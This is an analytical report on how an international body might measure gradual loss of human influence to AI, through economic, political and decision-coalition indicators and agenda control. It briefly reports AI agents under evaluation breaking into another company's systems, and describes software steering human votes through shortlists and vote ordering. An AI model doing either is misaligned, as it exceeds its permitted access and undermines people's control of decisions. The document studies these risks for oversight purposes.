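# Indicators and declaration criteria for international review of gradual AI disempowerment

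## What gradual disempowerment is and who could review it

Gradual disempowerment is a slow, possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture, without any single takeover. It would happen as artificial intelligence (AI) took over more of the work and decisions that keep these systems responsive to people. Human influence here means people's practical ability to set aims, challenge decisions and change arrangements. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), written when most discussion of AI risk concerned deliberate misuse or an AI system suddenly escaping control. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose influence over their institutions without either event, through many ordinary choices to use a cheaper or better machine. In 2019, the AI researcher Paul Christiano had described a similar "slow-rolling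 catastrophe" in which machine learning gets people more of whatever they can measure and less of what they care about.

Gradual disempowerment leaves no single disaster to investigate, so the natural way to detect it is to check periodically. The signs a reviewing body would look for depend on how the disempowerment happens.

### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures give people a fair amount of what they want. This is partly because people exert deliberate control by voting, striking, boycotting firms and choosing what to buy. It is also because these institutions have always needed people to run, and so have had to keep enough of them fed, educated and willing to take part. They think the second reason probably matters more, and that it is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

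The paper's economic example is a cup of coffee. Someone in a rich city can buy one on almost any morning because farmers, agricultural scientists, hauliers and baristas keep the supply going, most of them for their own gain. They don't have to care about the customer. They serve her because she has money, and she has money mainly because somebody pays for her work. Most of the American economy works this way. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and the share of GDP that goes to pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. If firms buy the work from AI systems instead, wages dry up, the customer's spending counts for less, and suppliers turn to whoever still has money, which may be firms buying electricity and computer chips for more AI. Coffee becomes scarce or expensive, though nobody decided to deprive her of it.

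The decline may not be visible at first. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a simplified model in which wages rise in the early years of automation, then collapse before machines have taken over every task. Rising wages in those early years would be equally consistent with optimistic and pessimistic forecasts.

The clearest case involving the state is tax. Most governments depend on taxing what their citizens earn, which gives them a reason to educate people, keep the economy productive and tolerate some demands for political influence. That reason is weaker in rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Their governments can pay for the loyalty of the elite and the army while asking little of anyone else, and citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics. If AI companies came to produce most of a country's output and pay most of its taxes, its government would be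 in a similar position towards everyone who did not own one. Elections could continue, but the government would no longer lose anything by ignoring voters.

Much of this argument rests on the comparison with oil, which is weaker than it appears. Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, and it has remained a democracy while taking in large oil revenues. Income that does not depend on citizens may weaken a government's ties to them mostly where those ties were already weak. But governments depend on citizens for soldiers and police as well as taxes. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that check too.

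Culture depends on people differently, because ideas and customs need human minds to carry them. Beliefs that ruined the communities holding them have tended to disappear along with those communities. AI systems that write, recommend and increasingly read material on their own could keep such beliefs going without human carriers. This part of the argument is the hardest to turn into something a reviewer could check, because culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty.

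### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth or even grow richer, but their share of economic resources and decisions shrinks. They might live on dividends, public payments or a universal basic income in an economy that is booming by every usual measure. Government could still provide low crime, quick services and regular elections, while politicians ask an AI system which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law is. For culture, Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America today, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal within the states around them.

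Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy around them is rich. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or suppliers might stop maintaining the infrastructure that only humans need. Kulveit and colleagues consider human extinction the most extreme form.

A reviewing body does not have to accept that last step. Its concern is relative disempowerment, which would presumably come first and which growth, income and crime statistics would hide. Reasonable people also disagree about whether relative disempowerment is harmful. Someone who likes the services and never cared for committee meetings may not regard having less say as a harm, and Kulveit and colleagues say the cultural version is "not obviously bad in and of itself". They worry that people with less say are less able to correct whatever goes wrong next.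 So the case for monitoring relative disempowerment rests largely on whether people could reverse it.

### How loss in one system spreads to others

Using one of the three systems to correct another can move the harm instead of removing it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state that responds to lost wages by taxing automation and paying everyone an income. The policy restores household income, but the government no longer depends on citizens for revenue. Citizens instead depend on the government, which depends on the companies that pay the tax and has less reason than before to listen to citizens. Regulating culture has a similar flaw, since a government with the power to shield people from manipulative AI content also has more power over what they read.

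Influence over one system also carries over to others, whatever its purpose. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using money to win favourable laws and attitudes. Companies, ministries and individuals also have the same incentive to use AI at the same time, because it does the job better or for less, so the systems may well weaken together.

The tobacco case also supports the opposite view, though, because many governments eventually banned the advertising and raised the duties against the industry's wishes. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that those governments still needed healthy workers and willing voters, and that a government which needed neither might not have acted. Nobody can test that reply on past cases, because every state so far has depended on its people. The paper shows how losses could reinforce one another, but not that they would outpace the corrections,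 and nobody yet has figures that would settle the question.

### Why this is awkward for international institutions

In a hypothetical case, a welfare ministry lets an AI system sort applications, and the queue halves. A year later the system drafts the decisions and officials sign them. When some of the officials retire, the ministry does not replace them because the remaining staff are keeping up. The appeals tribunal, short of money, buys software from the same supplier. Each step has a reasonable business case and harms no identifiable person, so no official has anything to report to an international body. Yet by the end, an applicant with a complaint may find no official who can explain the decision or has the authority to change it.

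Gradual disempowerment also has no identifiable date, whereas an epidemic can be dated from its first cluster of patients and a computer intrusion from its logs. Kulveit and colleagues list the point at which human influence becomes critically compromised as an open research question. They propose quantities to track, such as AI's share of GDP, but add that for many of the societal systems involved, we lack an outside reference point for judging how well they serve people.

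National governments could in principle monitor all this themselves. The argument for an international review is that countries compete. A country that keeps people in charge even when that is less efficient may fall behind one that does not, and Kulveit and colleagues fear a world in which the most powerful economies are those whose people have the least say. Restraint by one country would then achieve little, and each country would want to know what the others were handing over to AI.

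### The bodies that already review AI

The closest existing body to such a reviewer is the UN Scientific Panel on AI (formally the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence). The UN General Assembly set its mandate in resolution 79/325, adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The first co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

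The Assembly gave the Panel the main job of writing a yearly summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", with shorter thematic briefs as needed. The Panel's co-chairs may also update the Assembly up to twice a year. The Panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other interested parties that lasts at most two days. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue has the power to recommend measures to governments or declare that a condition exists. The Dialogue's co-chairs produce a summary, and those of the second Dialogue are to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities.

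Some less prominent terms of the Panel's mandate matter as much for a review of human influence. The Panel synthesises and analyses existing research, so it cannot assess how much a ministry has delegated if nobody has measured it. Its remit excludes military AI, so it could not cover armies, whose power to refuse orders is part of the argument about the state. Its secretariat has to work within existing UN resources and voluntary contributions. Tracking a trend over a decade requires a reviewer that lasts that long, but the General Assembly may reconsider the whole arrangement at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. By then the Panel will have issued perhaps two annual reports.

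The first of those reports, a preliminary one, came out in July 2026. In it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists human autonomy among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It writes that evidence of AI's effect on autonomy "is still emerging" and that the existing evidence consists of snapshots such as engagement figures and case studies, "but not the cumulative trajectory". A review of gradual disempowerment would need evidence of that trajectory. The Panel also finds that nobody has yet turned human oversight into a measurable requirement, with concrete expectations about when people step in and whether they can undo what a system has done. It warns that putting a human reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, does not automatically improve the result.

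The Panel's report contains parts of the wider argument but does not connect them into a single account of declining influence. The Panel notes, as a fiscal matter, that a shift of income from labour to capital could trouble countries that tax labour. In discussing development, it notes that countries relying on foreign models may gain access to AI while losing practical control over it. The phrase "gradual disempowerment" does not appear in the body of the report.

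The Panel's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, followed on 21 September 2026. It covers a breach that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the brief defines loss of control as people having no dependable way to steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it down. That definition suits a breach, but it would not cover the invented welfare ministry, whose software does what the ministry asks. Anyone with the password can switch the software off, but the ministry no longer has the staff who could do the work afterwards.

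The Panel's next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, scheduled for May 2027 in New York according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page. Governments may not pay attention to the report. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026) that such bodies need both political legitimacy and scientific freedom, and that those which lose the balance "lose authority and wither". The Panel has some protection because the UN neither reviews nor approves its findings. A finding that a particular government had let its citizens lose influence would test that protection much more than a brief about a hacked company.

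The International AI Safety Report is older than the Panel. Governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 commissioned it, and Bengio leads it. An interim version appeared in 2024, followed by editions in 2025 and 2026. Like the Panel, its writers assess the research and make no policy recommendations. According to dig.watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio, asked in February 2026 what had changed between the two editions, pointed to autonomous agents that run for long periods, hold credentials and interact with one another, all of which reduces human oversight. The Panel draws on the 2026 edition in describing what both call the evidence dilemma, in which a government that waits for good evidence about AI may get it too late to act.

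A third review, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), comes closer in form to what gradual disempowerment would require. Every five years it puts the same 12 questions to an expert committee and compares the answers with those from the previous round. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists among the 2026 edition's conclusions that the public has had little say in how AI is developed and deployed. The fixed questions are useful, but the answers are expert judgements, and five years is a long gap for this technology.

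Several governments and scientists now want a body with more authority than any of these. Twenty-two countries declared on 21 September 2026 that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", according to the dpa-AFX report *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres drew attention to a call for an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". In October about 400 scientists asked for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a register of serious security incidents, according to the news agency Report, in *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Both proposals rely on a trigger, either an incident or a model that reaches a capability threshold. Gradual disempowerment depends instead on how much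 influence people have handed over to AI, so a mediocre system used in every benefits office might reduce people's influence much more than a brilliant one that nobody uses.

International law offers a model for a formal alarm, the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare one under the International Health Regulations when an extraordinary event threatens to spread disease across borders and may need a coordinated response. The PHEIC is designed for outbreaks, which move fast and have an identifiable beginning. To justify a similar declaration about human influence, a body that reviewed AI at fixed intervals would first have to decide what to measure, obtain the data, and set in advance the values that would count as an emergency.

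## Deciding what the indicators should measure

Kulveit and colleagues' proposals for slowing gradual disempowerment include a list of things to measure. For the economy, the list starts with workers' share of GDP, which statistical offices already publish. It adds measures more closely tied to who makes decisions, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of large corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, the money AI systems spend without supervision, and how wealth divides between AI-heavy industries and those that rely on people.

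The political metrics are the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand the law; the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security services; and how much elections still change what governments do. The cultural metrics are the share of widely consumed content that AI produces, how common and deep relationships between people and AI systems are, and how the way ideas are passed on changes as AI spreads.

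Some of these items are much easier to measure than others. A statistical office could already count the words and cross-references in a year's statutes, but a high count would not by itself be evidence of AI disempowerment, since tax law was very hard to understand long before AI. Political scientists have argued for decades over how much elections change policy and have not agreed on a measure.

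Researchers have made more progress on measuring the AI-written share of published text than on any other cultural metric. Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that by late 2024 AI had written or altered about 18% of the text in American consumer-finance complaints, up to 24% in corporate press releases and nearly 14% in UN press releases. Kobak and colleagues (2025) looked for words that had suddenly become more common in biomedical abstracts and concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. Both methods estimate the share for a whole collection from its vocabulary, so they become less reliable as writers learn to avoid words typical of AI. The figures are also two years old, and they reveal little about AI's influence, because a press officer who has an AI system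 polish her announcement still chooses what to announce.

### Interaction effects and the missing reference point

Kulveit and colleagues also want to track interaction effects, where a change in one system affects the others, such as whether money earned through AI turns into political influence. These effects matter most to the argument that losses reinforce one another, and they are the hardest to measure. If AI companies' profits and their success in parliament rise together, one may have caused the other, or a government keen on AI may have caused both.

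*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes that the spiral of disempowerment begins in culture, where people form the values with which they govern the economy and the state. Distorted culture leads to distorted politics, then to poor regulation, then to faster adoption of AI. On this view, cultural indicators should move first. The paper says social media has already confirmed the mechanism by shifting elections and eroding trust, but the passage cites only one work for this, from 2014. The coffee example in Kulveit and colleagues' paper runs in the other direction, starting with lost wages and spreading outwards. A review that gave culture extra weight at the start would be assuming that the spiral begins there instead of testing it.

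A deeper difficulty, which Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, is the lack of external reference points. A thermometer maker can check her instrument against freezing and boiling water, but someone checking how well a state serves its people has to rely on elections, opinion surveys and public debate, and AI may be changing all of them. Voters may report that they are content because the government serves them well, or because AI-written news has changed what they expect of it. Without a fixed point, it is much safer for a reviewer to report that an indicator has changed since a given year than to say how much influence people have in absolute terms.

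Kulveit and colleagues' list is also biased, because most of its metrics count what AI takes on. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, argues that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose influence. In one of the futures it discusses, AI systems run society and nobody challenges them. A review that counted only what AI takes on would miss a ministry that cancelled its system after protests, or a union that won back a say over shift patterns, so it would need to count reversals too.

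It is also not settled what these numbers should indicate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that even in military AI, where chains of command are explicit, researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. It suggests that they could use methods such as time-series forecasting to detect the process before its worst effects arrive only once they have this framework.

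### Counting the groups that can settle a decision

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published in April by the American research organisation RAND, is a candidate for such a framework. Its model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a joint decision.

The model's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any member would leave the rest unable to settle the decision. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions (which groups in an organisation can settle decisions), the size of the minimal coalitions, and their composition (how many members are people and how many are AI systems).

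A hypothetical panel of five people decides planning applications by majority. Any three of them can settle a case, and there are 10 ways to choose three from five, so the panel has 10 minimal coalitions of three people.

If copies of one AI model take two of the seats and always vote together, the three remaining people can still settle a case by all agreeing, or any one of them can settle it by voting with the model. Of these 4 minimal coalitions, 3 include only one person. If the model takes a third seat, it has a majority by itself, and the two remaining people cannot affect the result even if they attend every meeting.

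The change is larger than the model's 40% share of the seats suggests. Voting theorists often ask how likely one member is to change the result if all the others vote by tossing a coin. On the all-human panel, a member decides the result only when the other four split two against two, which happens in 6 of 16 cases. With two copies of the model, a person decides the result only when the model is on one side and both of the other people are on the other, which happens in 2 of 8 cases. The model decides the result unless all three people agree, so in 6 of 8 cases, which makes it three times as likely as any person to do so.

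Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which AI reduces human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power and so become members of the decisive groups. In AI agenda control, AI systems shape which alternatives reach the people who decide. Variations on the planning panel show that the pathways affect the metrics differently.

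| The panel | Minimal coalitions | Fewest people in any of them | Coalitions that include AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Three people, after two seats are abolished | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Three people and two unrelated AI systems | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Three people and two copies of one model | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Two people and three copies of one model | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Five people choosing from a list that AI drew up | 10 | 3 | 0 |

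In the second row, disenfranchisement leaves fewer and smaller coalitions, all of them still human. Enfranchisement changes who belongs to the coalitions. The third and fourth rows have the same number of AI seats but different coalition counts, because two unrelated systems can disagree with each other and the two copies in this example cannot. A reviewer who knew only the number of AI seats could not tell these two rows apart.

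Moon and Boudreaux also find a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Any group able to settle anything must then contain the whole coalition, so each of its members has a veto and nobody outside it affects the outcome. Moon and Boudreaux propose monitoring for this end state so that a reviewer could estimate how far a society is from the point of irreversibility.

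Having only one minimal coalition, as in the end state, does not by itself show that people are disempowered. Five people who decide everything by unanimity also have just one, made up of all five, and they are not disempowered. Neither is a judge who sits alone, if her rulings can be appealed. The number of minimal coalitions measures how concentrated a decision is, whoever holds the power, and only a coalition's composition shows whether the holder is a machine. The end state is not necessarily permanent either, since a council could dismiss the three copies of the model the next morning if it had people ready to take the seats.

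In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux gives three practical reasons why a loss of power to AI could be permanent. The AI systems would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many decision-making structures at once would be costly and complicated. The last two reasons concern staff, training and money, so a reviewer would have to gather evidence on them separately from any count of votes.

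The model is also easiest to apply where there are rules on who votes, but most decisions are not made that way. When one official signs a benefits decision that software drafted, she is formally the decisive coalition, but if she always signs, the software in practice settles the case. Filling in the metrics for a ministry would therefore require finding out what happens as well as what the rules provide for. Boudreaux's own list of trends to watch is more practical: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI system has authority over one task or many.

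### When AI decides what reaches the table

The last row of the table is identical to the first. All ten coalitions of three people are intact, and each can still settle any case put to the panel. But suppose there were 20 possible sites for a new hospital and the software showed the panel only three. Even if all five members would have preferred one of the other 17, they could not vote for it. Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people do not know about options the AI has left out.

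Sometimes control over the order of voting is enough to decide the outcome. Suppose all three remaining sites, North, River and Station, reach the panel. Two members rank them North, River, Station, two rank them River, Station, North, and the fifth ranks them Station, North, River. In straight votes between two sites, North beats River by three to two, River beats Station by four to one, and Station beats North by three to two, so each site loses to one of the others.

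The software only schedules the votes. It pairs two sites, and the winner meets the third. North beats River, River beats Station, and Station beats North. If North and River go first, for example, North wins and then loses to Station. Whichever site the software holds back gets built, even though people cast every vote. Not every group has circular preferences like these, and members who knew one another's preferences could vote tactically to defeat the schedule. Software could also influence the outcome by leaving options off the list, which works without circular preferences.

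Long before AI, civil servants wrote shortlists for ministers, and committee chairs took items last to influence the outcome. But a minister can ask a civil servant what she left out, and can replace her. Useful indicators would therefore measure the shortlist itself. A reviewer could ask how many options existed, how many reached the panel, whether members can add their own, and how often they choose something from outside the list. For a sample of cases, someone could draw up a shortlist without the software and compare the two. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that researchers build benchmarks for how AI shapes alternatives, as well as for the number of people in decisive coalitions.

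### Use, delegation and disempowerment

Much of the public evidence on AI is about use, meaning how many firms or people have adopted it. Delegation is narrower, because an organisation delegates a decision only when an AI system makes it or in practice settles it. A newspaper may use AI every day to transcribe interviews without delegating any important decisions. Neither use nor delegation is disempowerment unless people also lose influence. An email provider delegates millions of decisions to its spam filter, but its customers keep some influence because they can look in the spam folder and change the settings.

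Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same distinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They write that delegation alone does not establish disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, alternatives that could replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They describe a path from a transfer of authority, through an erosion of agency, to the loss of any realistic way of restoring it, and they insist that each step needs its own evidence. Evidence that a ministry has handed over half its decisions bears only on the first step.

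It helps to separate three levels of delegation. At the lowest, AI advises and a person decides. At the next, AI decides and a person must approve. At the highest, AI decides alone. Some systems act unless somebody objects within, say, an hour. It makes sense to count those as deciding alone, because they do so when nobody is watching.

The middle level covers the widest range of real situations. An imaginary benefits office receives 100,000 applications a year. AI advises on 50,000 of them, decides 40,000 subject to an official's approval, and decides 10,000 alone, so on paper it decides 10% of cases by itself. An official who approves 210 files in a seven-hour day has two minutes for each, but a proper reading takes 20. She can properly check at most 21 of them, or one in ten, and signs the rest without a proper check.

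Human review in that office is effective only if the reviewer has the time, information and authority to change the outcome. Time is the easiest of these to measure. Information is missing if the file gives a score with no reasons, and authority is missing if officials must justify disagreeing with the score to a manager but need not justify agreeing with it. If only a tenth of the 40,000 approvals get effective review, AI in practice settles the other 36,000. Together with the 10,000 it decides alone, that makes its decision share 46%, not counting any remaining cases in which officials simply follow its advice.

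*Don't Tread on Me*, a commentary on AI and American democracy from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, sets a related condition from the citizen's side. Decisions that involve AI must stay under identifiable human authority and be transparent enough for people to contest. An office whose staff checked each file carefully but refused to tell applicants the reasons for its decisions could meet the condition about officials and fail this one.

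### Influence now and the chance of losing it for good

How much influence people have now is easy to confuse with how likely they are to lose it permanently. Suppose AI settles 80% of cases at one tax office, but the office trains new assessors every year and processes a week's returns by hand once a year. At a second office, AI settles only 30% of cases, but the last people who could do that work retired in the spring, and the single supplier holds the only usable copy of the records. People have less influence over the first office's decisions today, but they are more likely to lose their influence over the second's permanently.

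An indicator of delegation would rank the first office as the worse case, so a body worried about permanent loss would inspect the wrong office. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring it. Most indicators measurable this year describe the current state, not the probability of permanent loss. To say anything about that probability, a reviewer needs a view on how a given state leads to permanent loss, and there is no past case to test that view against.

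Putting the two on one scale makes the problem worse. For a related problem, Sienicki and Sienicki write the gap between what AI can do and what people can control as a subtraction, G = C_AI − C_control. They warn that neither term has an agreed measure, so the formula is shorthand for a comparison and doesn't yield a number. They add that a growing gap need not mean that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may still have margin to spare, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. The same caution applies to trends in human influence. A steep rise in delegation from a very low level may be harmless, and a flat trend may hide the fact that people lost a function years ago.

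### The objection from AI that does what its users want

Some researchers who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, doubt that delegating to well-behaved systems is disempowerment. A person who hires a good lawyer has not lost influence over her own affairs. If each AI system reliably served the person it worked for, people could hand over every decision and still get what they wanted, probably more of it than before. They could also ask their systems whether a new arrangement would leave them powerless, and refuse it if so. Shareholders and ministers have strong selfish reasons to ask. On this view, the remaining worry is that power will pass to a small number of people, an old problem with different remedies.

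The objection succeeds against indicators that treat a rising share of decisions made by AI as enough to show disempowerment. By that standard, anyone who is happy to let an accountant make decisions for them would also be disempowered.

Whether software does what its user wants is a much weaker indicator when the user and the person affected are different people. In a benefits office, for example, the user is the ministry, and software that does what the ministry wants may still leave an applicant with nobody to argue with. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions stay responsive because they depend on people, and loyal software would also weaken that dependence.

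People's wants can also change. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the first large-scale study of disempowerment patterns in real conversations with AI assistants, found that some users treated the assistant as an authority and some appeared to follow its scripts word for word in personal, value-laden decisions. Signs of potential disempowerment became more common over time in the user-feedback data, but the study could not establish why. It measured individuals in particular situations, so it cannot show what is happening to societies. Still, it makes "what the user wants" a less reliable standard, since some users were taking their wants from the assistant.

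Even if people's wants stayed their own, a loyal AI system might weaken their ability to check it. Researchers at MIT have modelled a community in which accurate AI saves each person the effort of learning, but that effort also maintains the community's shared knowledge. In the model, modestly accurate AI leaves people better off, very accurate AI leaves them worse off, and shared knowledge has a critical threshold. The result is theoretical, and nobody has located such a threshold in a real society.

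The two sides differ most sharply over competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect organisations that keep people in charge to lose ground to those that do not. The objectors reply that this loss is likely to happen only once. A firm that falls 5% behind its rivals once and then keeps pace is still 95% of their size ten years later, while one that falls a further 5% behind every year is about 60% of their size. Neither side has data, but researchers could narrow the disagreement by following organisations that keep effective human review and seeing whether they lose market share once or continually. If the objectors are right, a high decision share would be much less alarming.

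### Five tests for an indicator

The problems described above with the RAND metrics, the AI-written share of text and the decision share suggest what to ask of any proposed indicator.

An indicator is valid if it changes when human influence changes and stays the same when human influence does. A tax office that lets AI correct arithmetic mistakes increases the AI share of its decisions without reducing anyone's influence. The vote counts on the planning panel have the opposite problem, because they stay the same when software starts writing the shortlist. Reviewers can accept an indicator that is known to miss some changes in influence if another indicator detects them.

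An indicator is comparable if its value means the same thing in two countries and in two different years. One ministry will call a system decision support when its neighbour reports the same system as automated decision-making. Definitions of AI also widen with time, so a count can rise even when offices use the same systems in the same way. In the text studies, a new detection method can also change the estimates for past years. To keep the figures comparable, somebody has to write down the classes of decision and the levels of delegation, then recalculate the old figures whenever the rules change, which is tedious and expensive.

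How quickly an indicator must report depends on what the body might want to do with the result. If it takes four years to train an assessor, a report that the training scheme has closed is useful in the first year after the closure but nearly useless in the fifth. Slow statistics may be good enough for a function that people could take back from AI in a week.

Resistance to gaming matters more as consequences come to depend on an indicator. An office that wanted to look better could have an official click "approve" on every automated decision, which would move them all from the highest level of delegation to the middle one with almost no effort. It could also tell staff to change a few trivial recommendations a day. A supplier could sell copies of one model under two names, making the planning panel appear to have 10 minimal coalitions when it has 4. Indicators based on inspections or samples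 are harder to fake than those based on organisations' own reports, but they cost more and require governments to give inspectors access.

The remaining test is whether an indicator is linked to reversibility, meaning whether people could take back a delegated function, how quickly, and at what cost. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require them to keep the expertise, the institutional knowledge and the means of deliberating together. An indicator passes if a worse value means that taking the function back would be slower or more expensive. Decision share passes only indirectly, as the example of the two tax offices shows. The first office gets better evidence each year by switching the software off for a week and counting how many returns its staff can still process.

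## Measuring AI's share of economic output and business decisions

### Labour's share of income

National economic statistics are the easiest indicators to collect because governments already publish them, but they provide the least information about who makes decisions. To calculate labour's share of income, statisticians add up wages, salaries and benefits, estimate how much of self-employed people's income is pay for their work, and divide the total by the value of output. If AI replaced workers on a large scale, labour's share would fall as more of the income went to the owners of the machines.

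The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put labor's share of output for American businesses outside farming at about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest in a series that starts in 1947. This is below the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite for the whole economy, partly because it leaves out government, whose measured output is mostly pay. Most of the fall since 2000 came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the record low is not clear evidence of AI's effect. Economists have blamed import competition, weaker unions, the growth of very profitable firms with few employees, and the way statisticians treat self-employment, but disagree about how much each contributed. The share also moves with the business cycle, and in oil-exporting countries it falls when oil prices rise.

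Labour's share can also stay the same while people lose influence. A hospital that let software decide whom to admit, but kept all its staff to carry out those decisions, would pay the same wages as before.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has published a version of the comparison for itself. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company valued its own use of Claude at the prices it charges customers, and in April 2026 this value exceeded its monthly spending on personnel for the first time. The value kept rising, and in September it was more than 250 times its January level. The comparison favors Claude because it leaves out pay in company stock and values Claude at its selling price instead of what it costs to run. A price cut would lower the ratio of usage value to personnel spending even if nobody at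 Anthropic changed how they worked.

### AI's share of GDP

No statistical office publishes a standard figure for AI's share of GDP, but suppliers' revenue gives a rough one. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus for its planned share sale (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). A full year at the third-quarter rate would bring in about $67 billion, or about 0.06% of annual world output of roughly $120 trillion. If all the other suppliers together sold four times as much, a guess made only for illustration, the total would still be under 0.3%.

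This small figure understates AI's part in the economy because it leaves out free use and companies' use of their own models, including all of Anthropic's internal use of Claude. It also omits older kinds of AI, such as credit scoring and product recommendations, whose value appears in the output of banks and shops. Double counting causes an error in the other direction. When a software firm resells Claude, adding its revenue to Anthropic's counts the same dollar twice, whereas GDP counts only the value each firm adds.

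The most serious problem is that AI's share of spending can shrink as AI gets cheaper. Suppose a firm pays people $100 per report for 100 reports, then switches to AI for 90 of them at $1 each. It now spends $90 on AI and $1,000 on people, so AI accounts for 90% of the reports but only about 8% of the spending. If the price of an AI report halved, AI's share of spending would fall to about 4%, although the firm would rely on AI just as much.

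Valuing AI's work at what people would charge for it avoids this problem. Anthropic compared its users' coding sessions with freelance job postings and estimates that the value of the typical task rose by about 25% over seven months. But freelance rates may fall as AI competes for the same jobs, and users may ask for tasks they would never have paid a freelancer to do.

### Firms' adoption of AI

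The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks a large sample of American firms every two weeks whether they have used AI recently. The adoption rate is the share that answer yes, weighted to represent all firms, and in 2026 it was roughly one in five. In late 2025 the Bureau widened the question from using AI to produce goods or services to using it in any business function, and the rate went from about 10% to about 18%. Comparing 2024 with 2026 without accounting for this change would make adoption appear to have grown much faster than it did.

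The headline AI adoption rate counts a two-person bakery and a bank with 200,000 staff as one firm each. Large firms adopt AI more often, so a rate weighted by employment is higher. Neither rate measures how much a firm uses AI. A business owner who once asked a chatbot to write an advertisement and an insurer whose AI software settles most of its claims can both truthfully report using it.

Suppliers' data on how firms use their models comes closer to measuring delegation. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* described an early edition of the company's Economic Index, a regular analysis of how people use Claude. In that edition, nearly eight in ten business interactions were automated, meaning that the customer handed over the task instead of working on it jointly with the model. People using the Claude app for themselves were more inclined to work jointly, and in the edition that Anthropic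 (2026) published in January, joint work was again more common than automation in the app. Anthropic gets these figures by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. The figures cover only one supplier's customers, and they count reformatting a spreadsheet and rejecting a loan as one interaction each.

### AI-written code

Software companies record every change to their code, so they can estimate how much of it AI wrote. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. By spring 2025 he put the share above 30%. At Anthropic, Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's prospectus later put the figure at more than 90% of code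 contributions for September.

Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The prospectus also doesn't disclose how much of Claude's code goes into use without people altering it. The number comes from internal records that no outsider has verified, and it helps advertise a coding tool that Anthropic sells. Google's figure is for new code and Anthropic's May figure is for merged code, so even these two are not strictly comparable.

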